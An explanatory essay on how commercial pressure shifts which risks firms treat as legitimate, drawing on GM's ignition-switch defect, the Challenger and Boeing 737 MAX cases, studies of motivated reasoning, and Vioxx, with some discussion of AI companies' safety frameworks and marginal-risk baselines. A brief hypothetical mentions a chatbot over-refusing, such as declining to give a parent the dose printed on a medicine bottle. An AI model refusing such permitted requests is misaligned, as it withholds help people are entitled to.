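# How commercial pressure changes which AI risks a firm treats as legitimate

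## What does it mean for a firm to treat a risk as legitimate?

Companies that make cars, medicines or chatbots learn of more possible harms than they can act on, so they sort them. They treat some as safety defects, which can delay a launch or force a recall. They treat others as bad publicity, a matter of customers' taste or needless worry, and ship the product anyway. A company may move a danger from "safety" to a milder category because acting on it would reduce sales or take time, even though the danger hasn't changed and nobody has lied about it.

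A defect in a car shows how much can depend on how a firm labels a risk. Lawyers later interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents, so the decisions about the defect are unusually easy to trace.

### General Motors' ignition switch

In 2004 General Motors (GM) released the Chevrolet Cobalt, a small car whose ignition key turned too easily. A driver's knee, a heavy key ring or a pothole could knock the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM's specification called for a turning resistance of 20 newton-centimetres, plus or minus 5. In February 2002 an engineer at Delphi, the supplier, had reported a figure as low as 9.5, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, but GM's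 engineer for the part approved the switch anyway.

GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and a month later asked Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to explain the delay. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), a statement to the Senate, he reported that GM's engineers had known about the stalls from the start of production but did not consider them a safety issue because they thought a driver could still steer to the side of the road. So GM's staff classified the fault as "customer convenience". Valukas confirmed at a June 2014 hearing, printed as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), that they saw it as "something annoying but not particularly problematic". When a GM engineer shut off a Cobalt with his knee on a test drive in 2005, the company filed his report as an annoyance.

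With that label, the problem went to two committees that weighed changes to cars already in production. Valukas recounted in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) that GM told its dealers about the fault in February 2005 but not owners. On 1 March engineers presented one of the committees with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. In June GM opened an investigation into Cobalt stalls and closed it after five days with a plan for a service bulletin, according to company slides that the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) published. GM removed the word "stall" from the draft before sending out the bulletin late that year. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) quoted Valukas's explanation that "stall" was a "hot" word at GM because it might suggest that the company should recall the car. Only owners whose cars had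 already stalled and who had complained to a dealer heard about the remedy, an insert for the key.

The label also let GM reject a fix because of its cost. In March 2005 the Cobalt's engineering manager closed the case, according to a congressional memo reported by CBS News. The tooling and parts were too expensive, and GM wrote that "none of the solutions represents an acceptable business case". Members of Congress quoted that wording at a hearing published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2015). Besides the objections about cost, one engineer had called the switch "very fragile" and advised against touching it.

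Reuters (2014) obtained other emails from 2005 in which GM engineers priced a better switch at an extra 90 cents each, plus $400,000 for tooling. AllAboutLean's *Excerpt from GM Email on the GM Recalls* (2014) reproduces the rest of the sum: a volume of almost 500,000 switches, and a saving on warranty repairs of 10 to 15 cents a switch. At that volume the better part would have cost GM about $450,000 more and saved it perhaps $50,000 to $75,000. One engineer proposed to keep the old switch "until the piece cost can be eliminated or significantly reduced". Lori Queen, the executive in charge of developing GM's small cars, answered, "I'm not sure it's ok to wait." (Representative Diana DeGette cited a different GM document, with a cost of only 57 cents.)

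When a problem merely inconveniences people, it is ordinary management for a carmaker to decline to spend 90 cents to save 15. The same calculation was not acceptable for a safety problem, and Valukas recommended that GM reaffirm that the lack of a business case was no reason to close a file that involved safety.

GM's delay in fixing the ignition switch followed a similar logic. GM planned a new key, with a hole instead of a slot so that a key ring would pull on it less, but let a dispute with the supplier hold it up until 2009. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the original switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number, which misled GM's investigators for years. By 2011 GM's staff knew that airbags were failing in Cobalts and that the switch might be to blame. They did not realise that the part had changed until 2013, after an expert for a plaintiff's lawyer took two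 switches apart and compared them, and the recall took another ten months. Labelling the problem a safety defect would have started a legal deadline, because a US carmaker that identifies such a defect has five working days to tell the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM agreed to pay $35 million for missing that deadline.

GM at first counted 13 deaths. The compensation fund it set up under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and GM paid out $594.5 million, CNNMoney (2015) reported. Feinberg's office rejected 91% of 4,343 claims, according to Fortune (2015). But his staff did no technical evaluations of the crashes, and Autoblog (2015) noted that another factor, such as drink or an unworn seat belt, may have played a part in 61% of the eligible claims. The fund accepted a link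 to the switch in all 124 deaths, but nobody established the cause of each one forensically.

Valukas thought GM's engineers argued about cost because they had misunderstood the hazard, which would mean that money did not determine how they labelled it. GM took a similar position. Gardner Business Media, in *GM Recall Probe Finds "Pattern of Incompetence and Neglect"*, reported the company's view that it had regarded the flaw as a matter of customer satisfaction and so had never chosen between cost and safety. That may well be true of what people at GM believed, but a label can also keep people from seeing that they are making such a choice. People at GM made the trade-off in an email, to the cent, without having to recognise that they were weighing cost against safety.

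The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, did not accept that GM's senior people were so innocent. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points to more than 300 earlier safety recalls over stalling, and to a court case on the question that GM had fought and lost. The group reminded Valukas in a letter that the ruling dated from 1976 (Center for Auto Safety, 2014). DeGette added that GM had recalled some 15,000 other vehicles in June 2004 because they might stall. GM's staff could therefore have classed the problem as a safety issue, and their care over the word "stall" suggests that some of them knew what it implied. Reuters noted that GM was under intense cost pressure in those years, which supplies a motive, but none of this proves that anyone picked the milder label to save 90 cents. The evidence is much firmer on what followed from the label than on why GM's staff chose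 it.

### Risk categories and legitimate risks

A **risk category** is the label a firm gives a danger. The label determines who handles the danger, what proof they need and whether the danger can stop a product. A **legitimate risk** is one the firm accepts as a reason to spend money, or to delay or change a product. "Legitimate" describes how the firm treats the risk and leaves open whether the risk is real. The Chevrolet Cobalt's ignition switch was dangerous for a decade before GM treated it as a legitimate risk. A firm can also spend heavily on a danger that turns out not to exist.

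**Reclassification** means moving a risk to a higher or lower category. In October 2005 a GM employee tried to move one up after she hit a pothole at 45 miles an hour in a Chevrolet Impala, the engine died, and the driver behind swerved around her. She wrote to colleagues that this was "a serious safety problem" and that she was "thinking big recall". GM recalled that model in June 2014.

**Commercial pressure** is the influence of revenue, growth targets, investors, launch dates or competitors on a decision. It can arise in routine work without an order from management, such as when an engineer must make a business case for a 90-cent part or a team's product is due out next week.

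### Where a firm decides the category

Firms seldom hold a meeting to ask whether a risk is legitimate. The answer comes out of routine decisions, many of which look clerical.

A severity scale is one such place. Engineers who log a fault usually have to grade its severity, and the grade determines how quickly someone responds and how senior that person is. At GM, the first entry for the Cobalt's stalls in the company's problem-tracking system was labeled a non-safety issue, and people who later took over the file inherited that label.

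Launch reviews come at the end of development, when managers decide whether a product is ready. They sort findings into "blockers", which must be fixed before release, and faults that go on a list for later. A reviewer can agree that a fault is real, put it on the list and still approve the launch.

When a danger falls outside every team's remit, the firm either doesn't classify it or treats it as the kind of problem handled by whichever team happens to take it. In 2007 NHTSA staff mentioned to GM that airbags in Cobalts were failing to inflate. GM's product investigators did not pursue it, and the matter passed to an investigator attached to the legal department, who worked on possible lawsuits. He kept a chart of the crashes until 2009, and Valukas told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that nothing else happened in that time.

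A firm's budgets, including pay, show which risks it treats as legitimate more clearly than its managers' statements do. If a danger has no staff, no testing time and no effect on anyone's bonus, the firm does not treat it as a reason to spend money. GM tied bonuses to "quality", and Mary Barra, its chief executive, testified that safety was part of that measure. Valukas had reviewed the scheme but could not say how GM quantified it.

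A firm's published policies also show which risks it treats as legitimate. GM's engineers had told reporters that a stall was not a safety issue, but Barra told Congress in 2014 that it now was. In AI, the most important of these policies concern frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of general capability of their time. An AI company's safety framework is its published policy on which severe dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Outsiders can compare this year's text of a published policy with last year's, which they can't do with an entry in a tracking system.

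### What the lower categories permit

Suppose testers find that a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose for a medicine. If the company calls this a safety defect, it delays the release until engineers fix the problem or someone with the power to block it accepts the remaining errors. If the company uses any of the usual lower categories, the release goes ahead, but what happens next varies a good deal.

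If the firm treats the wrong doses as a *public relations* problem, its communications staff handle them. They prepare a statement, and engineers patch the particular answer that a journalist found. The firm takes public attention as its evidence of a problem, so it sees no need to respond to an error that no one reports, however many users the error reaches.

A product team might instead call the risk a *user preference*. Some people want direct answers about medicines and others want to be told to see a doctor, so the team tests both versions and keeps the one people like, or adds a setting. The team then uses satisfaction scores and continued use in place of evidence about harm. GM used the label "customer convenience" in a similar way, turning a question about injury into one about how much annoyance was worth fixing.

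When a firm treats what chatbots may say about medicines as a *policy matter*, the question goes to its lawyers and government-relations staff, who can reasonably answer that legislators should settle it for the whole industry. The firm may sincerely argue for a rule and change nothing until there is one.

*Overcaution* differs from the others because it describes the safeguard itself as the problem. If the chatbot used to decline questions about doses and users complained, a manager can blame the refusals and remove them. Anyone who wants to keep the refusals then has to justify them. Sometimes the manager is right, for example when the chatbot won't tell a parent the dose printed on a medicine bottle.

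### Denying a risk, ranking it low and never looking

The complaint that a firm "ignored" a risk can mean several things, and different evidence answers each of them.

If a firm denies that a harm happens, data can prove it wrong. GM's engineers knew that cars were stalling but ranked the problem low, so more reports of stalls were no help. By DeGette's count, GM received more than 130 warranty claims over about a decade from owners whose cars had shut off in this way, and each one confirmed what the engineers already believed. To change a low ranking, someone has to show that the harm is worse than people assumed or that it leads to another harm.

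The Cobalt's stalls did lead to another harm, which nobody at GM looked for. According to Valukas, the engineers who investigated the car in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that a key in the accessory position disabled the airbags. GM's own databases held information that would have helped connect the stalls to the disabled airbags, and people outside the company made the connection in 2007. NHTSA did not do much better, since it considered a formal investigation of the airbags in 2007 and 2010 and decided against one both times. Not looking is the hardest of these failings to prove from outside, because a company that has run no test can truthfully say it has no evidence of harm.

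A firm can also be right to put a problem in a low category. Barra reminded the committee that a car has about 30,000 parts. A manufacturer that halted production over every complaint would sell no cars, even safe ones. Caution can cause problems for customers too. By mid-June 2014 GM had announced 44 recalls that year, covering more than 20 million vehicles, and some owners received a warning letter months before a replacement part was available. Barra knew of no deaths connected with the latest recall, which covered more than 3 million cars. Even GM's new policy on stalling left room for a lower category. A stall now counted as a safety issue if a defective part had caused it, but Barra pointed out that drivers also stall when they run out of petrol.

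## How can commercial pressure move a risk into another category?

Suppose a company's analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new feature harms users. The company might withdraw the feature this year but keep a similar one next year, even though its analysts again put the chance of harm at 30%. Withdrawing a feature has become more expensive, so the managers want to be surer that it is harmful before they do it.

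### How sure a firm must be before it acts

An **evidence threshold** is how probable a harm must look before a firm acts on it. Medicine has a formula for setting such a threshold, because doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient before they know whether the patient is ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates this formula, which comes from the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who isn't.

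A firm can reason in the same way. Let p be the probability that the harm is real. Let W be the cost to the firm of acting wrongly, such as the sales it loses by withdrawing a harmless product. Let L be the cost it bears from a missed harm, for example in lawsuits and lost customers. If the firm acts, it wastes W only when there was no harm, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × W. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. Acting is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to:

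p > W/(W + L)

This is Pauker and Kassirer's rule with W for H and L for B. (Acting also costs money when the harm is real, so L stands for what the firm loses beyond that cost.)

Suppose W = 10 and L = 90, in millions of dollars. The threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%, if the firm pays for the whole harm. But customers and bystanders usually bear much of it. If the firm bears only 10 of the 90, its threshold rises to 10/(10 + 10), or 50%. If the product then succeeds and withdrawing it by mistake would cost 190, the threshold rises to 190/(190 + 10), or 95%. A harm that the analysts judge 30% likely is above the first threshold but below the other two, even though their estimate and the victims' suffering are the same in all three cases.

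Some of that rise may be reasonable. A popular product does more good, so withdrawing it by mistake does more damage, and even a firm that paid for all 90 of the harm would now have a threshold of 190/280, or 68%. But W also includes sales that would go to a competitor, and losing those hurts the firm but not its customers. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta used a threshold of 95% for fraud, banning advertisers only when its systems put the probability of fraud at least that high.

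Few firms do such a calculation. Staff are more likely to experience a higher threshold for acting as a request for better evidence. After its subscriptions double, a chatbot company that used to act on a cluster of complaints might ask for a controlled trial before acting.

Asking for better proof can be scientifically reasonable. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. *The Limits of Conventional Justification* (Ohnesorge, 2020) reviews the argument that how much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. A self-interested demand for more evidence is therefore hard to tell from a careful one. Vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastics, is an example. Researchers had linked it to liver and brain cancer, but in a study for the Chemical Manufacturers' Association, the epidemiologist Richard Doll left every brain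 cancer out of his estimate of deaths, on the grounds that nobody had yet independently confirmed that link. Industry used such studies to hold off regulation, and toxicologists later overturned the finding.

The philosopher Torsten Wilholt would call research biased if it breaks its field's usual standards to get a preferred result. Ohnesorge objects that those standards may themselves suit the industry. AI companies have few established standards to break. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Barkett, Graham and colleagues point out that industry practice becomes the baseline where a technology has no mature standard.

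### Severity, measurement and budgets

A firm can keep its threshold the same but change what it counts as severe. For example, a company that used to record any hospital visit as a serious injury might start recording only deaths, and most of its serious injuries would disappear from the next report.

Companies can have good reasons to define severe risks narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes its members' safety frameworks as focusing on "a narrow subset of risks that are severe and irreversible", with thresholds at which a company may pause a model. Few companies would agree to stop a launch over a long list of lesser harms, and many developers cover those harms in other policies. But a definition limited to irreversible disasters excludes a chatbot that leaves millions of people slightly worse off, however large the total harm. If a company removes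 a danger that used to be on its list, it has reclassified that risk.

If a firm doesn't measure a harm, p stays low because nobody has a reason to raise it. A company might test its chatbot's medical answers only in English, even though half of its users write in Spanish. Ohnesorge describes a more elaborate case. Bisphenol A, another ingredient of plastics, resembles human oestrogen, and many government-funded studies found that it caused cancer. Industry-funded researchers could truthfully say that they had tested it and found it harmless, but they kept using a strain of rat known to be insensitive to oestrogen.

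Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The department responded by changing the model's assumptions about how interest rates affected income from deposits. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Kroll and colleagues blame a wish for short-term profit and a culture that rejected bad news.

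A firm can also limit safety work with a **revenue guardrail**, a cap on how much income a safety team's actions may cost. An online marketplace might let its fraud team block suspicious sellers until the blocked sales reach 1% of the quarter's total. The team can use whatever threshold it likes for blocking sellers until it reaches the cap. After that, it may have to leave up even sellers it is certain are fraudulent, so it has to choose which frauds to leave alone. GM's demand for an "acceptable business case" worked like a cap set close to zero, since a better switch had to pay for itself.

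A cap can limit time instead of money, and the pressure behind it need not be commercial. Kroll and colleagues cite the USS *Scorpion*, a submarine the US Navy lost in an accident after cutting safety-critical work from its overhaul to get it back into service faster during the Cold War. There is still a fair case for some limit, because a fraud team that never has to account for the honest sellers it blocks has little reason to avoid blocking them.

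### Who decides, and what they compare the risk with

A firm can change a risk's category by changing who makes that classification. If a manager who has promised a March launch must decide in February whether a fault should block it, the manager feels nearly all of W and very little of L. For a safety reviewer, it is almost the reverse. The two could agree that a harm is 30% likely and still make opposite decisions. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without veto power among the hazards they see in AI companies, though they base this diagnosis on earlier disasters, not on a count of how many companies work that way.

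Even a regulator can let a company judge the risks of its own product. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. Barkett and colleagues note that Boeing employees, acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had done much of the safety analysis that the agency nominally oversaw. When the FAA's engineers raised concerns, its managers overruled them. The arrangement was practical because Boeing's staff knew the aircraft best, and it had worked well enough for decades that the FAA came to trust Boeing's work instead of checking it.

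The people deciding can also compare a product's risk with that of competitors' products instead of with no risk at all. **Marginal risk** is the risk that a product adds to a chosen baseline, which can be a world without AI, the company's own previous model, or the risk that competitors' products already cause. Suppose a company finds that its model can write convincing scam emails. If two rivals' models can do the same, the company can record the added risk as zero. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, some AI companies' safety frameworks now let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

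GovAI accepts that measuring marginal risk is often sensible. People committed cyberattacks long before chatbots existed, so a new model shouldn't be blamed for all of them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the same approach for dangers that AI increases but does not create, provided that companies state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

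A baseline made up of competitors' models moves whenever a riskier model is released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Suppose five companies release models in turn, each allowing 2% more successful attacks than the last. Each company can truthfully report an increase of 2%, but successful attacks will have risen by more than 10% in total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to boiling a frog slowly. The problem could get worse if companies also count the models they expect rivals to release, because expecting others to be reckless would give each company a reason to be reckless too.

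### Growing used to warning signs

People can also stop seeing a danger as a danger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, reissued in 2015), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the **normalisation of deviance**, in which people in an organisation gradually come to accept departures from its safety standards as normal. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

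The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with rubber seals called O-rings between them to hold back hot gas. On earlier flights, engineers found that the gas was eroding the seals and openly documented it. They added a heat-resistant putty and made other repairs, and the shuttle kept returning safely. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Under pressure from NASA, their managers overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F.

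Barkett and colleagues describe a reversal of the burden of proof. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop one had to prove that it was unsafe. The engineers didn't have enough data on cold weather to do so. It was as if the threshold for stopping a flight had risen from a 5% chance of disaster to 95%.

Each safe return seemed to support the decision before it, but a run of good luck is weak evidence. A rocket with a 4% chance of exploding on each flight has more than a one-in-three chance of completing 24 flights in a row. Similarly, a chatbot's safety staff might accept one alarming conversation in ten thousand, hear of no injuries, and then regard two in ten thousand as normal for the next model.

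Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine that, from the official report, "it looked like you had amoral, calculating managers". Documents in the National Archives changed her mind because they showed that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedures. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she explained that "behaviour that outsiders see as objectively deviant can become normal" to people inside. A firm in that position would have no misconduct to admit, since its staff would have followed the rules at every step.

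We can't tell from *Challenger* whether revenue drives the process, because NASA was trying to keep a launch schedule and wasn't selling anything. Boeing is a better example of commercial pressure. After Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing modified the old 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines costly simulator training. Boeing first intended MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, to act only in rare situations when the nose was pitched steeply upwards. It later widened the system's authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and its staff judged each change acceptable.

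Barkett and colleagues believe something similar is happening at AI companies, where each model that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next. They admit that they have no "smoking gun" and that AI companies are far more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing was, but they argue that awareness won't be enough if the organisation stays the same.

### Motivated reasoning

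A higher threshold or a cap on costs would move a risk into another category even if nobody's beliefs changed, but beliefs tend to shift too. **Motivated reasoning**, the tendency to find a preferred conclusion more convincing than the evidence warrants, directly lowers p, the estimated probability of harm. For example, an analyst who would have estimated a 30% chance of harm instead estimates 8%, which is below even the 10% threshold.

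*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can argue for one side and then judge fairly in private. The 112 participants were divided into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. Each agent advised their buyer or seller on the company's value, and also gave a valuation that only the experimenters would see. Agents earned an extra $3 if this private valuation came within $3 million of the figure chosen by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million, so they had a reason to be impartial. Even so, the private valuations averaged $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents.

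The agents knew their role might have affected them but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their figure by $130,000, but their figure was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

Some agents received a flat fee and others earned more if their side did well in the sale, but the bias in their private valuations did not differ significantly. With only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, taking a side was enough to produce a large bias. A product team may therefore underrate its product's dangers just because the product is theirs, and the bias might remain even if the firm stopped paying bonuses.

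Conflicts of interest can sway professionals too. Moore and his co-authors gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five invented cases in which a company's accounts pushed the limits of the rules. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved the accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, so they had good reason to be wary. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing.

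Listing the weaknesses in one's own case can reduce self-serving bias more than a warning about the bias does. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 98 business students play plaintiff or defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages and guessed what a judge had awarded. The plaintiffs' guesses were $21,783 higher on average. When other students first listed the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was $4,676. In earlier work, the researchers had told people about the bias, which made no difference because people expected to see it in their opponents and thought themselves immune.

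The effect of an incentive can also depend on when people learn about it. In Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues' *Bribing the Self* (2020), advisers recommended one of two investments and earned a commission that depended on their choice. They were more likely to give biased advice if they learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments. A firm could therefore have its safety staff grade a risk before telling them the launch date or expected sales.

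### Explanations other than money

When a firm moves a risk to a lower category, the simplest explanation is that it has learned something. New tests may show that a harm is rarer than people feared, and keeping the old category would then be a mistake. Barkett and colleagues concede that safety researchers' resignations and AI companies' policy revisions could both come from organisations that are "learning and adapting under difficult conditions".

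Law and politics can also move a risk into another category. A new government might repeal a rule, or attack companies for enforcing one, and a firm may respond within days even though its sales haven't changed. This kind of pressure overlaps with commercial pressure, because a fine or a lost government contract is a cost and enters L or W in the same way as other costs. It still helps to separate the two, because a legislature can reverse a change that a legislature caused.

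Some teams downgrade risks because they can't cope with the number of alarms. Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had come to handle routine anomalies informally, without reporting or analysing them. Barkett and colleagues explain that the organisation could not sustain treating every anomaly as a potential crisis. This habit could develop without pressure to meet sales targets, although money may have influenced how many staff the plant employed.

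People also change their standards of evidence for the sake of their values. *Inconvenient truth and inductive risk in Covid-19 science* discusses health experts who played down the benefits of masks to save supplies for health workers, and scientists who dismissed the idea of a laboratory leak because they feared it would encourage xenophobia. Both groups plausibly asked for more proof of a claim they found inconvenient, and neither was protecting revenue. Staff at a technology company who strongly believe that adults should decide for themselves what to read might likewise downgrade a harmful-content risk without any commercial pressure.

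### Five tests for an outsider

These explanations predict different things, so an outsider can test them, starting with whether the evidence changed before the firm's position did. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing the timing of AI companies' policy revisions with outside events. If the companies are learning, their revisions should follow new safety information, and if standards are slipping, the revisions should follow competitors' moves. The new evidence also has to support the change. Silicon Valley Bank altered its model after a new result, but the result was a warning. The test is weakest in fields like AI, where news arrives every week and something relevant will have come out shortly before almost any decision. A competitor's launch can also provide real evidence, if the model has few safeguards and little goes wrong.

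Another test is whether the firm would accept the same argument about a risk that costs less to address. If a company won't act on a harm until a second study confirms it, does it also wait for a second study before announcing a benefit? The economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues tested professionals in a similar way. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Conflicts of Interest*, they had heard objections to a hospital's new conflict-of-interest policy and wondered whether these would "seem as ridiculous" if they concerned a different field. They found signs of motivated bias in medicine and among financial planners. GM does poorly on this test because in 2004 it recalled other vehicles that might stall, yet its staff treated the Cobalt's stalls as an inconvenience. A defender of GM could reply that the two faults differed technically.

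Comparing organisations with different stakes comes closest to an experiment. Moore and his co-authors could assign auditors to a client at random, so the client must have caused the difference. Outside the laboratory, organisations differ in many ways besides what they stand to lose. The split between government-funded and industry-funded studies of bisphenol A is strong evidence mainly because the choice of rat offers a specific explanation for the split. Agreement among firms can also mislead if the whole industry is under the same pressure. But NHTSA sold no cars, and it twice decided against formally investigating the Cobalt's airbags, which suggests that people could miss that danger without a financial motive.

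The direction of the changes also matters. A firm that is learning should find some risks worse than it expected and others milder. If the two were equally likely, the chance that eight changes would all loosen the rules would be 1 in 256. But a firm may make several changes for one reason, which makes such a run more likely. Barkett and colleagues expect learning to leave capability thresholds more qualified or stronger, and slipping standards to make the language more permissive. That seems too simple, because a company that began with very strict rules for an unfamiliar technology might rightly loosen most of them as it learned.

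The most direct test is whether staff gave revenue as the reason in internal records, as in GM's emails about the price of a switch. But a mention of cost doesn't prove much on its own, since firms price nearly everything they do, including the changes they go on to make. A record that doesn't mention money proves even less. GM's staff avoided the word "stall", and the agents in Moore's experiment could not have written down a bias they didn't know they had.

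The tests can give conflicting results, as they do for GM. The emails and the 2004 recall suggest a financial motive, while NHTSA's inaction suggests that people didn't understand the fault.

### Leaks, court papers and people who quit

Several of these tests need documents that firms don't publish. Outsiders mostly get them from leaks, lawsuits and former employees, and each source is biased in its own way.

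People who leak papers choose which ones to release, usually to make a point. They may include an alarming proposal but leave out the record of the meeting where managers rejected it. One analyst's draft slide deck can also look like company policy. Outsiders can easily misread even a complete file. After reviewing the exchanges between the *Challenger* commission and a NASA manager, Vaughan concluded that the commission "did not understand the language" that people at NASA used, and so had misunderstood how they made the decision.

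Court papers are fuller, and the other side can challenge them, but lawyers have searched them for the most damaging sentences. They also come from an unusual set of cases, because people sue when someone has suffered harm. A firm that downgraded a risk and turned out to be right seldom has to hand over its emails. Barkett and colleagues see this as the most basic limit on their argument, since the full record exists only after a failure. Court papers can therefore show how a firm reclassified a risk but not how often such decisions end badly.

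Readers of court papers also know the outcome. Babcock and colleagues define hindsight bias as the tendency to view the present as having been more predictable than it was. A memo that mentions a small chance of injury would look routine if no one had been hurt, but it looks damning after an injury. They cite an experiment in which people showed less of this bias after giving reasons why things might have turned out differently. A reader of GM's emails could do the same by asking how many other emails engineers wrote about cheap parts that year, and how many of those parts never hurt anyone.

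People who quit can explain what the documents leave out, such as who was in the room and what everyone understood a phrase to mean. They are also more likely than their colleagues to have lost the argument, and some leave to start or join a competitor. Confidentiality agreements may stop them from giving details that others could check. Employees who stay have the opposite bias, because their pay and often the value of their shares depend on the company. Barkett and colleagues propose reading many such accounts together and treating agreement between independent ones as corroboration. But former colleagues talk to one another and read the same news, so matching accounts may not be independent. A dated memo written before the dispute is better evidence than a later memory of it.

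## What did drug companies do with side effects that threatened sales?

Outsiders can check how a drug company describes problems with its products more closely than they could check how GM did. To sell a medicine, a company tests it on volunteers, records what happens to each of them and sends the results to a regulator. If the company describes a side effect as something milder, anyone who obtains the records can recount the cases. Merck, GlaxoSmithKline and Purdue Pharma all sold drugs whose prospects depended on how people described a side effect, although the evidence about Purdue is thinner.

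### Vioxx and the heart attacks

Merck sold Vioxx (rofecoxib) as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 helps produce inflammation and pain, while COX-1 protects the stomach lining and helps blood platelets clump into clots. Vioxx blocks only COX-2, so it should cause fewer ulcers, but it doesn't reduce clotting as naproxen does.

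Merck sponsored a trial called VIGOR to test the claim about stomachs. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reports that researchers in 22 countries randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx (rofecoxib) or naproxen. The Vioxx group took 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and nobody took a placebo. Over a median of nine months, 56 people on Vioxx had a confirmed ulcer, bleed or similar event, compared with 121 on naproxen.

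The trial paper reported that 0.4% of people on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. It described the difference as a lower risk with naproxen, about a fifth of the risk with Vioxx, though the same figures could have been described as a fourfold increase with Vioxx. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the trial's researchers suggested that naproxen protected the heart, much as aspirin does. If so, the extra heart attacks reflected a benefit of naproxen rather than a side effect of Vioxx, and Merck had no defect to fix.

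That was a reasonable hypothesis in 2000. Naproxen does interfere with clotting, and the researchers had foreseen that people on the older drugs might have fewer heart attacks, so independent committees reviewed the cardiovascular events. Other evidence was mixed. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) note in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* that pooled data from other randomised trials showed no significant difference in risk between Vioxx and a placebo. Merck responded to the result by telling investigators in its other trials to let patients take low-dose aspirin, a precaution that made sense whichever drug was responsible for the difference.

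The published percentages represented 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. For the hypothesis to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, although with so few cases the true figure could have been below 30%. Nobody had shown that naproxen protected the heart at all, and in January 2002 an observational study found that people who took it had roughly the same risk as people who took no drug of that kind. Merck kept to its explanation, as The Tan Sheet's *Merck Defends Inaction on Vioxx VIGOR Data, Cites Naproxen Heart Benefit* reported.

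The case for Vioxx depended heavily on which explanation people accepted for the extra heart attacks. The drug's best selling point was that it prevented the worst stomach problems, such as perforations and severe bleeds. There were 16 of these on Vioxx, 21 fewer than the 37 on naproxen. If Vioxx caused the 13 extra heart attacks, they had to be weighed against that benefit.

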